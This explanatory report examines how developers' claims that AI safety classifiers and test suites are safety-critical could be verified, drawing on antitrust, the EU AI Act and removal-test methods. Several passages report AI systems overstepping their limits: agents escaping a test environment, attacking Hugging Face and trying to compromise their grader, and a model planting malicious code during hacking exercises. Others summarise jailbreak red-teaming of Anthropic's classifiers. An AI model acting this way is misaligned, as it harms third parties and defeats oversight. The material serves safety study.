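# Verifying developers' claims that AI components are safety-critical

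## What does it mean to declare an AI component safety-critical?

Developers of AI systems such as chatbots usually surround the language model that writes the answers with other software, such as filters that stop certain requests, tests that each new model goes through before release, access controls and logs. Some of these components exist to prevent harm. A component is safety-critical if its removal or failure would materially raise the risk of harm. A declaration is a developer's own statement to a register or an authority, whether voluntary or required, that a component is or is not safety-critical. Such a statement can create rights or duties, so it matters whether it is true and whether anyone outside the company can find out.

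A limited search of research papers and the web found no register of safety-critical AI components and no proposal for one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) comes closest by proposing a registry of safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a whole system is safe enough for a given use. One tool would help the developer build the case, another would check it for completeness and compliance, and the registry would keep the validated versions for later oversight. A component such as a filter or a set of tests would presumably enter the registry only as evidence about the larger system. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes licensing and filing schemes and official certification programmes among its indicators of government action. Any of these could include a list of critical components, but none is such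 a list by itself. Evidence about how declarations that a component is safety-critical work in practice must therefore come largely from neighbouring fields.

### A filter and a set of tests

A safety classifier is a model that screens the inputs or outputs of an AI system and blocks or flags harmful ones. The developer typically trains it on examples labelled harmful or harmless, and it then scores each new message. If the score passes a threshold chosen by the developer, the software refuses the request, cuts off the answer or sends the conversation to a human reviewer. A stricter threshold stops more of the dangerous requests but also more innocent ones, such as a student's question about anthrax vaccines. The classifier acts on traffic directly, so its protective effect occurs when it blocks a message.

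An evaluation suite is a set of tests, with scoring rules, for measuring what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Running the suite doesn't change the system, so it reduces harm only if someone acts on the score, for example by delaying a release, adding a filter or retraining the model. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes a scheme by Alaga and Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work, the discovered capabilities are studied, and work resumes only once certain safety thresholds are reached. The tests are very important to preventing harm in versions of the scheme where developers commit beforehand to act on the results. Without such a commitment, or public pressure in its place, the same test scores might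 not prevent any harm.

Suppose a chatbot maker registers two components and declares both safety-critical. One is a classifier that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. The other is a suite of a few hundred biology questions and tasks that test how much a new model could help someone work with dangerous microbes. The company's managers look at the results when they decide whether to release the model.

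### Three claims in one declaration

That declaration contains three separate claims:

- the purpose claim, that the component is meant to prevent or reduce harm;
- the importance claim, that risk would be materially higher without it;
- the identity claim, that the component described is the one actually in use.

The purpose claim can easily be true when the importance claim is false. Suppose the company built its classifier in good faith to stop weapons requests, but the underlying model already refuses nearly all of them and a filter run by the cloud host catches the rest. Switching the classifier off would change hardly anything. The reverse can also happen. Suppose the company caps the length of prompts to save on computing costs, and the only known trick for getting weapons advice out of the model needs a very long prompt. The cap guards against a serious risk, although nobody designed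 it to. The company is unlikely to declare it, since no one there thinks of it as a safety measure.

The identity claim can fail while the other two hold. For example, the company might register the classifier in March, then replace it with a smaller, faster version in June without updating the register entry. The entry may still accurately describe the March version, but that version no longer runs anywhere. The claim can also fail if the declared classifier protects the consumer app but business customers reach the model through an interface that bypasses it.

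For the suite, the importance claim depends on how people use the scores. The biology tests may be well made and the scores accurate, but if the managers had fixed the launch date and would have released the model whatever the score, the tests have reduced no risk. A reviewer who examined only the questions would miss this. The identity claim can fail much as it did in the June swap, for example if the release team saves time by running only fifty of the several hundred questions on the register.

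Claims about a component's purpose, importance and identity need different kinds of evidence. Design documents and internal messages are evidence about its purpose, a comparison of the system's risk with and without the component is evidence about its importance, and technical records of what software is running are evidence about its identity. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) distinguishes assessment, the ability to evaluate AI systems, from verification, the ability of developers or third parties to verify claims about them. A claim about importance requires both, because someone has to measure what the component contributes and an outsider has to be able to confirm the measurement.

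### Relevant, critical, effective, safe

A component is safety-relevant if it has any bearing on preventing or reducing harm, which is a very low bar. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024), a study of self-driving cars, points out that virtually every safety-relevant component of such a vehicle also matters to its overall functioning, and that an ordinary passenger car has more than 30,000 parts. Chatbots have fewer parts, but most of them would also qualify. The login system keeps out banned users, the logs help investigators, and the language model's training affects what it will refuse. A register open to every safety-relevant component would therefore include most of the product.

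Safety-critical is a narrower term because it depends on how much risk the component removes. Let R₀ be the risk without the component, R₁ the risk with it, and m the smallest increase in risk that counts as material. The importance claim is that R₀ − R₁ is at least m. If the developer doesn't state m, nobody can refute the claim.

A component can also be effective without being critical. Suppose users send the chatbot 1,000 seriously dangerous requests, and the classifier stops nine in ten of those the model would otherwise have answered. If the model refuses 990, ten requests would get an answer without the classifier and one does with it. If the model refuses only 400, the figures are 600 and 60. The classifier is equally effective in both cases, but it prevents nine dangerous answers in the first and 540 in the second. Whether nine is material depends on the harm, and it might well be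 for biological weapons but would not be for insults.

A poor classifier can be critical too. If it stopped only half of those 600 requests, it would prevent 300 dangerous answers and let 300 through. The chatbot would still be unsafe, but removing the classifier would double the number of dangerous answers. Customers would therefore be wrong to read "safety-critical" on a register as a mark of quality.

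Running a component that has a safety purpose can still lead to harm. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 AI agents escaped a closed test environment in July 2026 while OpenAI was running tests on an evaluation suite named ExploitGym. Hundreds of the agents attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to compromise the system that was grading them.

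### Why developers might overstate or understate

A developer has a reason to claim safety-critical status for a component that does not merit it (over-declaring) when the status brings a benefit, and to deny or omit the status for a component that does merit it (under-declaring) when the status brings a duty.

Antitrust law, which protects competition between firms, offers a well-documented example of a possible benefit. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead explains that courts typically condemn some agreements between competitors outright, such as those to fix prices or restrict output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. AI developers who test each other's models or agree to pause development are competitors making agreements. Felstead expects most such work to survive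 a legal challenge, but argues that the uncertainty alone may deter companies. He surveys several safe harbours, which are rules that would protect defined kinds of cooperation.

One of them is the Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act, a draft statute from the Law Reform Institute. It would exempt the exchange of information or assistance relating to a frontier model risk if the exchange is "for the purpose of preventing, investigating, or mitigating" that risk. This exemption rests on a purpose claim and does not require the work to lower the risk, let alone by a material amount.

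Felstead's other main legislative option would amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. That law already applies the more lenient rule of reason to qualifying joint research, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would include such agreements if they are demonstrably linked to risk mitigation and result from a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. In a shorter, later piece, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead gives newly identified vulnerabilities and emergent dangerous capabilities as examples of what could trigger a permitted pause, and presents the narrow drafting as a guard against abuse. Requiring a demonstrable link to risk mitigation comes closer to requiring an importance claim, but neither piece offers a general test of what counts as safety work.

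The safety-critical label would probably help the chatbot maker little if it only wanted to write its biology tests with a rival. Felstead thinks the 1993 Act likely already covers joint work on testing protocols and the exchange of technical benchmarks. But if the two companies also agreed not to release any model that scores above a certain level on the tests, they would be restricting output, and under Felstead's amendment their legal protection would depend on the link between the tests and a real risk. Companies would be most tempted to over-declare in this case, because a test that slows everybody down can benefit those already ahead.

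One respondent in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a business lobby's survey of unnamed experts, recalled a long history of industry collaborations that set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". *The “Safety” Cartel*, from the newsletter aicentral, argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over whether and when a competitor's model clears it. It bases this argument on incentives and gives no case of an AI developer rigging a test.

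There is also doubt that developers need the benefit. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who holds that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver to coordinate with those companies on safety. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an exemption at the same time.

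Some lawmakers have sought an antitrust exemption anyway. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an attempt to put a narrow one into the annual defence legislation. NDTV Profit describes a bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would let AI companies share information about topics including loss of control over AI systems and biological threats. The chatbot maker's tests would fit that description because of their subject, regardless of how much they mattered to safety. So the sceptics may be right that the label adds little for plain information sharing. The case is different for agreements on the pace of development, which, according to Holland & Knight, existing safe harbours only partly protect.

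Developers would also have a reason to describe ordinary components as safety-critical if a patent pool, in which members license patents to one another, were reserved for safety-critical components. Owners of telecoms patents have similarly over-declared them as essential to a standard. The AI industry recently acquired a patent pool, SAIL, but its entry condition has nothing to do with safety. Marks & Clerk describe its scope as foundation-model technology only. MLex reports that SAIL is modelled on the Open Invention Network, whose members agree not to assert patents against the Linux software ecosystem and in return get access to a shared pool and protection from other members.

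Declaring a component safety-critical could also help a developer get public funding. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, makes the economic case for such funding. Everyone benefits from safety but the company bears the costs, so companies tend to spend too little on it. The paper also observes that some safety measures advance an AI system's capabilities, or require advanced capabilities to work. This overlap makes it easy to label capabilities work as safety work to get funding. For example, the chatbot maker could use a safety grant to commission expert biology questions, then later use them to train a better biology assistant.

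Duties attached to the safety-critical label, by contrast, give developers a reason to avoid it. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) explains, for instance, that a component's status as a "safety component" under the EU AI Act can help bring a system under the rules for high-risk AI. A company that expects paperwork, outside assessment or a new approval for every update has a reason to describe its classifier as a convenience feature. Liability may add to this incentive. If the company has stated in writing that only its classifier keeps users from getting weapons instructions, and the classifier fails, the statement will help a plaintiff. The same company might call its biology tests vital when it seeks protection from antitrust law, but leave them off a register that brings inspections.

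### When somebody checks

An authority that does not want to take declarations on trust can check them at different times. An entry check is done before a declaration is accepted on the register. A sampling check covers a randomly chosen share of the declarations already registered. A dispute-triggered check starts only when a competitor, a user or an authority contests a declaration. Reuel and colleagues describe a similar choice for AI policy in general, between rules that apply in advance and adjudication after the fact, and note that the better option may depend on technical details.

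The antitrust proposals contain rough versions of two of these. The Justice Department's business review procedure works like a voluntary entry check. Companies describe a planned collaboration, and the department says it does not presently intend to sue, says it will sue, or declines to state its intentions. It can still act later even after a favourable answer. The Law Reform Institute's draft is closer to a dispute-triggered check, since the exemption would apply without prior approval and the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission could ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Felstead suspects that no AI developer has asked for a business review partly because the department might decline to state its intentions, which would leave the company more uncertain than before and afraid of investigation.

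## What does European law ask developers to declare, and who checks it?

The European Union's 2024 AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and puts most of its duties on the providers of "high-risk" ones, meaning the companies that develop these systems and put them on the market. They must manage the system's risks, document how it works, allow for human oversight and show that it meets the rules. The Act defines a "safety component", and that status can help make a system high-risk, but no provider has to declare that a filter or a test suite is safety-critical. Some providers must, however, declare in a database that a system is not high-risk, a rare example of a register of AI developers' own declarations.

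### Purpose or danger

Under Article 3(14), a component of a product or of an AI system is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its breakdown would endanger people's health and safety, or property. In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) amended the law to specify that a component fulfils a safety function where its "intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate ..." to the health and safety of persons or property.

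The provider decides what that purpose is. The European Union's lawmakers confirm this in recital 7, part of the law's explanatory preamble, and say they changed the old wording because it left providers unsure and risked covering systems that did not deserve the high-risk label. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list the main evidence of purpose as instructions for use, technical documentation and promotional materials, all of which the provider writes. The purpose test therefore requires the provider to claim a purpose, but not to say how important the component is. A camera system that stops a robot when someone steps into its work area would pass, even if a fence already kept everyone out.

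The failure test depends on what a malfunction could cause. The Commission gives the example of an AI system that tunes the burner of a household gas appliance to save fuel. Although saving fuel is not a safety function, the system is a safety component if the appliance's design means that a malfunction could cause a fire, an explosion or a build-up of carbon monoxide. Software that only schedules the heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, since a malfunction would at worst leave the house cold or raise the bill.

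In a summary table, the Commission rates the provider's control as high under the purpose test and lower under the failure test, which relies mainly on the system's architecture and the ways it can fail. A company that wants to avoid the status can rewrite its manual to present a safety feature as a convenience, but this doesn't change what happens when the feature fails. The Commission uses lane assistance in cars as an example. A manufacturer may intend it to make driving more pleasant, but the car can still hit someone if it steers unexpectedly.

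The Commission adds that the danger must be more than theoretical, but sets no figure for how likely or serious it has to be. So the failure test has no equivalent of m, the smallest increase in risk that counts as material.

It also differs from an importance claim, and the difference affects how a reviewer would check it. If engineers removed the burner software and ran the appliance on fixed factory settings, the appliance would use more gas and be just as safe, or safer. A removal test, which compares a system's risk with the component switched on and off, would therefore find that the software prevents no harm, although a malfunction could kill someone. For a safety classifier, checking the effect of removal and checking the effect of malfunction would mostly give the same answer, because the main danger in either case is that harmful requests are no longer blocked.

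The Omnibus also added Article 6(1a), under which AI systems that serve solely non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance, convenience or quality control are not safety components. Under Article 6(1b), they still count as safety components if their failure would endanger health and safety. Article 6(1b) doesn't mention property, although Article 3(14) does, so it is unclear whether a convenience feature is a safety component if its failure could damage only property, for example by flooding a basement.

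The law required guidelines by 2 February 2026, according to Datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), but the European Commission did not publish a draft until 19 May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026. The guidelines were apparently still a draft on 12 November, when Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) described them as one. The draft quotes the pre-Omnibus definition, though its account of a safety function closely matches recital 7. Even the final version will not be binding, and the Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

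### Where the chatbot's classifier stands

The classifier that blocks requests for help with biological weapons seems to fit the definition, because it is a component of an AI system and its purpose is to prevent risks to people's health and safety. A filter that blocks encouragement of suicide would probably fit too, but a filter for insults probably would not. The biology test suite is a harder case because the company runs it before release and customers never use it, so one could argue that it isn't a component of the chatbot.

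Fitting the definition does not give this company any duties under Article 6(1), though. That article makes an AI system high-risk only if the system is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks it against the rules. Regulated products are those covered by a fixed list of EU laws, such as those on toys, lifts, medical devices and gas appliances. A general chatbot on a website is not among them, so the company's duties under Article 6(1) would be the same whether it called its classifier a safety component or a convenience feature.

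That could change if a toymaker put the chatbot inside a talking doll. A filter that stopped the doll from telling a child to drink bleach would then have a safety function in a regulated product. If toy law required third-party assessment of the doll, the filter would be high-risk. The filter's code might be identical in both products, so a register of components would have to record which product each one runs in as well as what it is.

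Even for the doll, an independent body might never examine the filter. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards, which are technical standards the EU accepts as a way to meet its rules. For classification, the European Commission's draft still treats such products as needing third-party assessment, so following the standards does not remove the high-risk label. But the European Union's Omnibus keeps the manufacturer's option to skip the outside body, as long as standards or equivalent official specifications cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in a version from October 2026, reports that only one of the planned standards for high-risk AI, the one on quality management, had come out.

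The Omnibus moved machinery to a group of products to which most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly. The laws for those products are to add corresponding requirements later. The Commission's example from May, a camera that stops a robot, now falls mainly under machinery law.

Another part of the Omnibus comes closer to judging a chatbot's classifier by its effects. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems not built for this purpose if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Recital 12 lists content classification and filtering among the possible safeguards. Under the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently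 reduce" the likelihood of the banned output. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a note by the law firm William Fry, concludes that providers of general-purpose image, video and audio tools will need to be able to show that their safeguards are adequate. Whether a product is legal could therefore depend on its classifier, but the provider does not have to declare the classifier to anyone first.

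The chatbot's underlying language model may also fall under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports on an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others. The signatories object that the most demanding duties for frontier AI rest on providers' self-declarations, and want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and similar matters. The biology tests are more likely to come to a regulator's attention under the general-purpose rules than as a safety component.

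### Declaring that a system is not high-risk

An AI system can also become high-risk through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Systems on the list are high-risk by default. Article 6(3) makes an exception for those that pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing decisions. To use the exception, the provider must intend the system to do at least one of the following:

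- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of something a person has already done;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare the ground for an assessment that falls within Annex III.

A system on the list that profiles people is always high-risk.

If the chatbot maker sells employers a version that puts CVs into a standard layout, it can plausibly call this a narrow procedural task. If the product also scores candidates on how well they are likely to perform, the exception no longer applies, because such scoring is profiling. A version that writes a short summary of each CV is harder to classify, since a summary can influence the person who reads it. According to Legal 500, classification under the Commission's draft depends on the system's actual influence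 on employment decisions, so a system may still be high-risk even if a human formally makes the final decision.

Before putting the product on the market, a provider that relies on the exception must document its assessment under Article 6(4) and register itself and the system in an EU database under Article 49(2). It must give the documentation to a national authority on request, but nobody has to check or approve the assessment before the product goes on the market.

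The database lists whole systems, so an entry for the CV tool need not mention any filter inside it. Article 49 does not cover AI in lifts, toys and other regulated products, so a manufacturer that decides its software is not a safety component does not have to register that decision. The nearest thing to a list of safety components is for critical infrastructure. Annex III includes AI systems used as safety components in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas or electricity, and providers must register the high-risk ones nationally. Such an entry would cover an AI system that protects a power grid, but would not single out the parts that make the AI system itself safe.

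### How an authority can reopen the classification

Article 80 deals with providers that have wrongly used the exception. It gives the job to market surveillance authorities, which police products already on sale. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The authority must have sufficient reason to consider that the system is high-risk after all. It can use the EU database to decide what to look at, and outsiders can send it complaints.
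2. It evaluates the system against the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines.
3. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply with the Act and take corrective action, and can set a deadline. If the system is in use in other countries too, it informs the Commission and the other member states.
4. If the provider does not comply in time, it faces a fine. The authority can also restrict the system or take it off the market.
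5. If the authority establishes that the provider misclassified the system in order to avoid the high-risk requirements, the provider faces a fine even if it then complies.

Article 80 refers to the Act's general rules on penalties without naming an amount. The most likely maximum is the one for breaches of a provider's duties, which for a large company is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The higher figure in Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), €35 million or 7%, applies to prohibited practices such as social scoring.

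A provider that makes an honest mistake and corrects it on time can avoid a fine under Article 80. This seems fair when the law is hard to interpret. But a company that deliberately under-declares may also risk little more than having to comply later, unless the authority can prove its motive. Emails in which managers discuss how to stay out of the high-risk class would help prove it, but the authority would have to know to look for them.

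The AI Office, part of the European Commission, would be the authority for the chatbot maker's CV tool. The European Union's Omnibus put it in sole charge of systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model they run on, with exceptions that include regulated products and critical infrastructure. The AI Office can inspect premises, question staff, appoint independent experts, and order a provider to explain a system and give access to it. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to step in, and the office must reply within four months saying whether it will.

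These powers would allow a much more thorough review than the database alone does. In practice, though, Article 80 is mainly a check triggered by disputes, because an authority needs a reason for suspicion before it can carry out a full evaluation. An authority could also pick database entries at random and ask for the documents behind them, but the Act does not require it to.

### The fight over the register

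In November 2025 the Commission proposed deleting the duty to register exempted systems. Providers would still have had to document their assessments and produce them on request. The Commission argued that registering these systems was disproportionately burdensome because they pose no significant risk. That argument holds only for systems that providers have classified correctly, and the register is one of the few ways for anyone else to notice a mistake.

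European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, objected that companies could then exempt themselves from the high-risk rules without the public knowing. With the CV tool, for example, a rejected applicant would have no way of learning that the vendor had declared it not high-risk. The duty to keep documents is also a weak substitute for registration if an authority has never heard of the product and so can't request its assessment.

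The final law kept the duty to register but cut the information providers must enter. The Omnibus deleted the short summary of the provider's grounds for the exemption and the list of member states where the system is available. Providers must still give the system's name, its intended purpose and the condition in Article 6(3) on which they rely. In recital 22, lawmakers call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" and describe the lighter version as more proportionate.

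This compromise mainly disadvantages outsiders. A journalist could look up the CV tool and see that its maker claims it performs a narrow procedural task, but not why. The journalist could still spot a mismatch between the stated purpose and the claimed condition, but a weak argument behind a plausible entry would go unnoticed unless an authority asked for the full assessment. The compromise probably saves providers little effort, since they must work out their grounds anyway.

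### Can developers classify their own systems?

There is no record yet of how well this arrangement works, because the classification rules do not apply until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to Legal 500, these dates do not depend on when the missing standards arrive. Systems already on the market by then will generally come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. A CV tool launched in 2026 and left largely unchanged might not be covered by those rules for years, unless it was meant for public authorities, which have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

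*Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) does, however, offer some evidence of how people cope with the classification itself. The researchers turned the Act's rules into a web tool that asks users a series of questions to arrive at a risk class, and tried it on 78 employees of one company with more than 100,000 staff. Eleven applied it to AI systems from their own work while the researchers watched, and the researchers used what they saw to improve the tool. The other 67 then used the tool alone, while it logged their clicks, and filled in a questionnaire.

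"Safety component" was one of the hardest terms. Machinery law defines it differently, so someone who knew that definition could misclassify a system without noticing. Participants found even the right definition vague, and there was no case law to help them interpret it. They also struggled to judge whether a product needed third-party assessment, which requires detailed knowledge of each product law. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported trouble with particular questions, and nine mentioned this one. In a follow-up survey of the observed group, only half agreed that they felt confident classifying a system with the tool on their own.

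Participants found it easier to classify systems with a clearly defined purpose, and often struggled with multi-purpose or unfinished ones. Chatbots have a very wide range of uses, so their makers can expect the same difficulty. Definitions and examples were the most popular forms of help. Participants rated having an expert available as especially helpful, but fewer than one in ten of those working alone looked up an expert's contact details.

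The study examined what people found difficult and what helped them, so it does not measure how many declarations in a real register would be wrong. Its participants all worked for one employer, and data collection ended before February 2025. The new definition and the Commission's examples may have made the term "safety component" easier since then. But the participants had a tool that lawyers had checked, and probably little to gain from a convenient answer. A company facing all the high-risk duties would have a reason to resolve every doubt in its own favour. As long as careful people can honestly disagree about the terms, an authority will find it hard to prove under Article 80 that such a company misclassified its system on purpose.

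## How can a reviewer test whether a safety classifier matters?

The EU rules cover what a component is for and what a malfunction could cause, but not how much risk the component removes. The most direct way to measure this for a safety classifier is a removal test, which compares how much harm gets through with the classifier on and off.

### The removal test, step by step

To test the chatbot maker's claim that its classifier for biological weapons requests is safety-critical, the reviewer first defines the harm precisely enough that two graders would mostly agree on what counts. "Answers with at least half the technical detail that the same model gives without safeguards" is a better definition than "dangerous answers", which is too vague. The reviewer also has to decide whether to count single answers or people who get every answer they need to make a weapon.

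Next, the reviewer needs a set of harmful requests, including disguised ones like those real attackers write, and a sample of ordinary messages to check for wrongful refusals. Ordinary customers ask for help with weapons so rarely that a test on their messages alone would probably find no harm, whether the classifier was on or off. The company should not supply all the harmful requests, since it may have trained the classifier on similar ones.

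The reviewer then sends every request to the system with the classifier on and again with it off, keeping everything else the same, including the model, its instructions and any other filters. The classifier's threshold should be the one customers get, because a company could tighten it for the test and relax it afterwards. (Proving that the tested classifier is the one in use is a separate problem.) Language models can answer the same request differently each time, so each one is worth sending several times.

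The reviewer then compares the numbers of harmful outputs and wrongful refusals, because a classifier that blocked every message would prevent all the harm but make the product useless. The reviewer needs to decide in advance how to count refusals. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested language models as screeners of biological sequences, and one model refused to process 83% of the toxin sequences and 38% of the harmless ones. Its detection rate differed about tenfold depending on whether refusals were counted as detections or excluded. A removal test can avoid most of this problem by dividing the number of harmful outputs by the number of harmful requests sent, including those the model itself refuses.

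Finally, the reviewer states how uncertain the result is. Suppose that out of 1,000 harmful requests, ten get a harmful answer with the classifier off and one does with it on. At the usual 95% confidence level, one in 1,000 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. The reviewer could say that the classifier very probably helps, but not that it cuts harmful answers tenfold.

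### Risk achievement worth

Nuclear risk analysts have a similar problem when they judge how much a pump or valve matters to a plant's safety. One of their measures, risk achievement worth, divides the plant's risk with a component failed by its risk when running normally. A value of 1 means losing the component doesn't change the risk, and a value of 10 means the risk goes up tenfold.

Suppose the chatbot has two classifiers, one that screens requests and one that screens answers. The model fails to refuse 30% of harmful requests. Of those, the input classifier misses 10% and the output classifier misses 20%. If the misses are independent, meaning that the output classifier is no more likely to miss the requests that the input classifier missed, then 0.6% of harmful requests (0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2) get a harmful answer.

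Suppose instead that the output classifier misses everything the input classifier misses, perhaps because the company trained both on the same examples. The baseline is then 0.3 × 0.1, or 3%.

| | Independent misses | Output classifier misses everything the input classifier misses |
|---|---|---|
| Both classifiers on | 0.6% | 3% |
| Input classifier off | 6% (risk × 10) | 6% (risk × 2) |
| Output classifier off | 3% (risk × 5) | 3% (risk × 1) |

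In the right-hand column, the output classifier is redundant. The purpose claim is still true, since the company built the classifier to stop harmful answers and it would stop 80% of them on its own. But the input classifier already catches all of those, so the importance claim is false. The output classifier may still have some value as a backup if the input classifier sometimes goes down, and a fuller calculation would include such outages in the baseline.

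Redundancy can also make two important components look unimportant. If both classifiers missed the same 10% of requests, switching off either one would leave the risk at 3%, but switching off both would raise it to 30%. A reviewer who tested them only one at a time would conclude that neither was critical, and the company might then drop both. So the reviewer should also test combinations.

Risk achievement worth is a ratio, so it doesn't measure the amount of harm. A classifier that prevents nine dangerous answers can have the same ratio as one that prevents 540. It makes sense to report the difference, R₀ − R₁, alongside the ratio.

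### Anthropic's tests of its own classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published something close to a full removal test. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained an input classifier and an output classifier on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. They wanted to stop jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards), especially universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of questions in a dangerous field.

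To compare results with the classifiers on and off, the researchers combined known and new jailbreak techniques to ask ten questions about chemical weapons. They discarded prompts that got nothing harmful even from a model without safety training. They also set aside 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data. An attempt succeeded if the answer covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unrestricted model's answer, including at least two harmful ones. Without classifiers, 86% of the attempts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded. With both classifiers on, fewer than 5% did, so removing them would multiply the risk by more than 17 on this traffic.

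The researchers also found that the classifiers raised the share of conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones, and that running the system took 23.7% more computing. They had set the classifiers' thresholds to catch as much of their own jailbreak dataset as possible within limits on wrongful refusals, so an outside reviewer would want to repeat the test with attacks the company had never seen.

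The paper's best-known result comes from an earlier prototype. An estimated 183 active participants spent about 4,700 hours attacking it for bounties of up to $15,000, and none of their reports showed it answering all ten target questions in even half the detail of an unrestricted model. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which is too much for a commercial product. A declaration that combined the prototype's resistance to human attackers with the later version's low refusal rate would describe a system that nobody had tested.

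Sharma and colleagues also added the layers one at a time, using a random sample of prompts from the bounty programme. The attack success rate was about 16% for a model without safety training, 14% with safety training, 2% with an input classifier added and 0.5% with an output classifier added as well. Removing the output classifier would multiply the success rate by 4, and removing both classifiers would multiply it by 28. Removing only the input classifier could multiply it by anything from 1 to 28, because they report no result for the output classifier without the input classifier, which one more run would have provided.

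*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest successor, which uses a probe, a classifier that needs very little computation and reads the model's internal activity as it writes. If the probe rates an exchange as suspicious, a larger classifier also checks it, and the two scores together determine whether the system blocks it. In a month-long trial run in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the computation required.

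Hired attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of the eight target questions. Attackers had found 13 in 695,000 attempts against an older design with separate input and output classifiers. The rates are about 0.005 per thousand attempts for the new system and 0.019 for the old one.

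This compares two generations of classifier, so it can't show how much risk would rise with no classifier at all. It would help a reviewer judge whether the company could safely go back to the old version, but even for that the evidence is weak, because a single vulnerability is very little to estimate a rate from. If the two systems were equally easy to break, chance alone would give the new one a result this favourable about one time in seven.

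### Why testing with the classifier off is not enough

In September 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026), a test of OpenAI's model with its cyber classifiers off. The researchers gave the model difficult hacking exercises in simulated environments and checked whether it attacked anyone outside the exercise. In 29% of runs it went as far as trying to plant malicious code in somebody else's open-source software, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, two earlier OpenAI models.

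The 29% is only an estimate of R₀, the risk without Astra's classifiers. Measuring how much the classifiers matter also requires R₁, the risk with them, and AISI did not report the same scenarios with the classifiers on. Their risk achievement worth would be 29 if they cut the rate to 1%, but less than 1.2 if they cut it only to 25%, in which case they would hardly matter in these scenarios. Souly and colleagues think it likely that the safeguards would have blocked much of the behaviour, which is a reasonable expectation, but nobody measured it. Comparing Astra with the older models doesn't help either, because it shows the effect of changing the model.

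AISI had a good reason to run its scenarios with the classifiers off, because it wanted to know how the model itself behaves and working classifiers would have hidden that. A reviewer who wants to know whether the classifiers matter could rerun the same scenarios with them on. The reviewer would have to score whole runs, since an agent blocked at one step may try another route.

The AISI study includes a proper two-arm test, but it tested a sentence in the instructions rather than a classifier. In the ten scenarios that had most often provoked attacks in early testing, the researchers added a line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, so the risk was about six times higher without the line. Astra's classifiers would probably matter less with the line in place, because they would have far fewer attacks left to stop.

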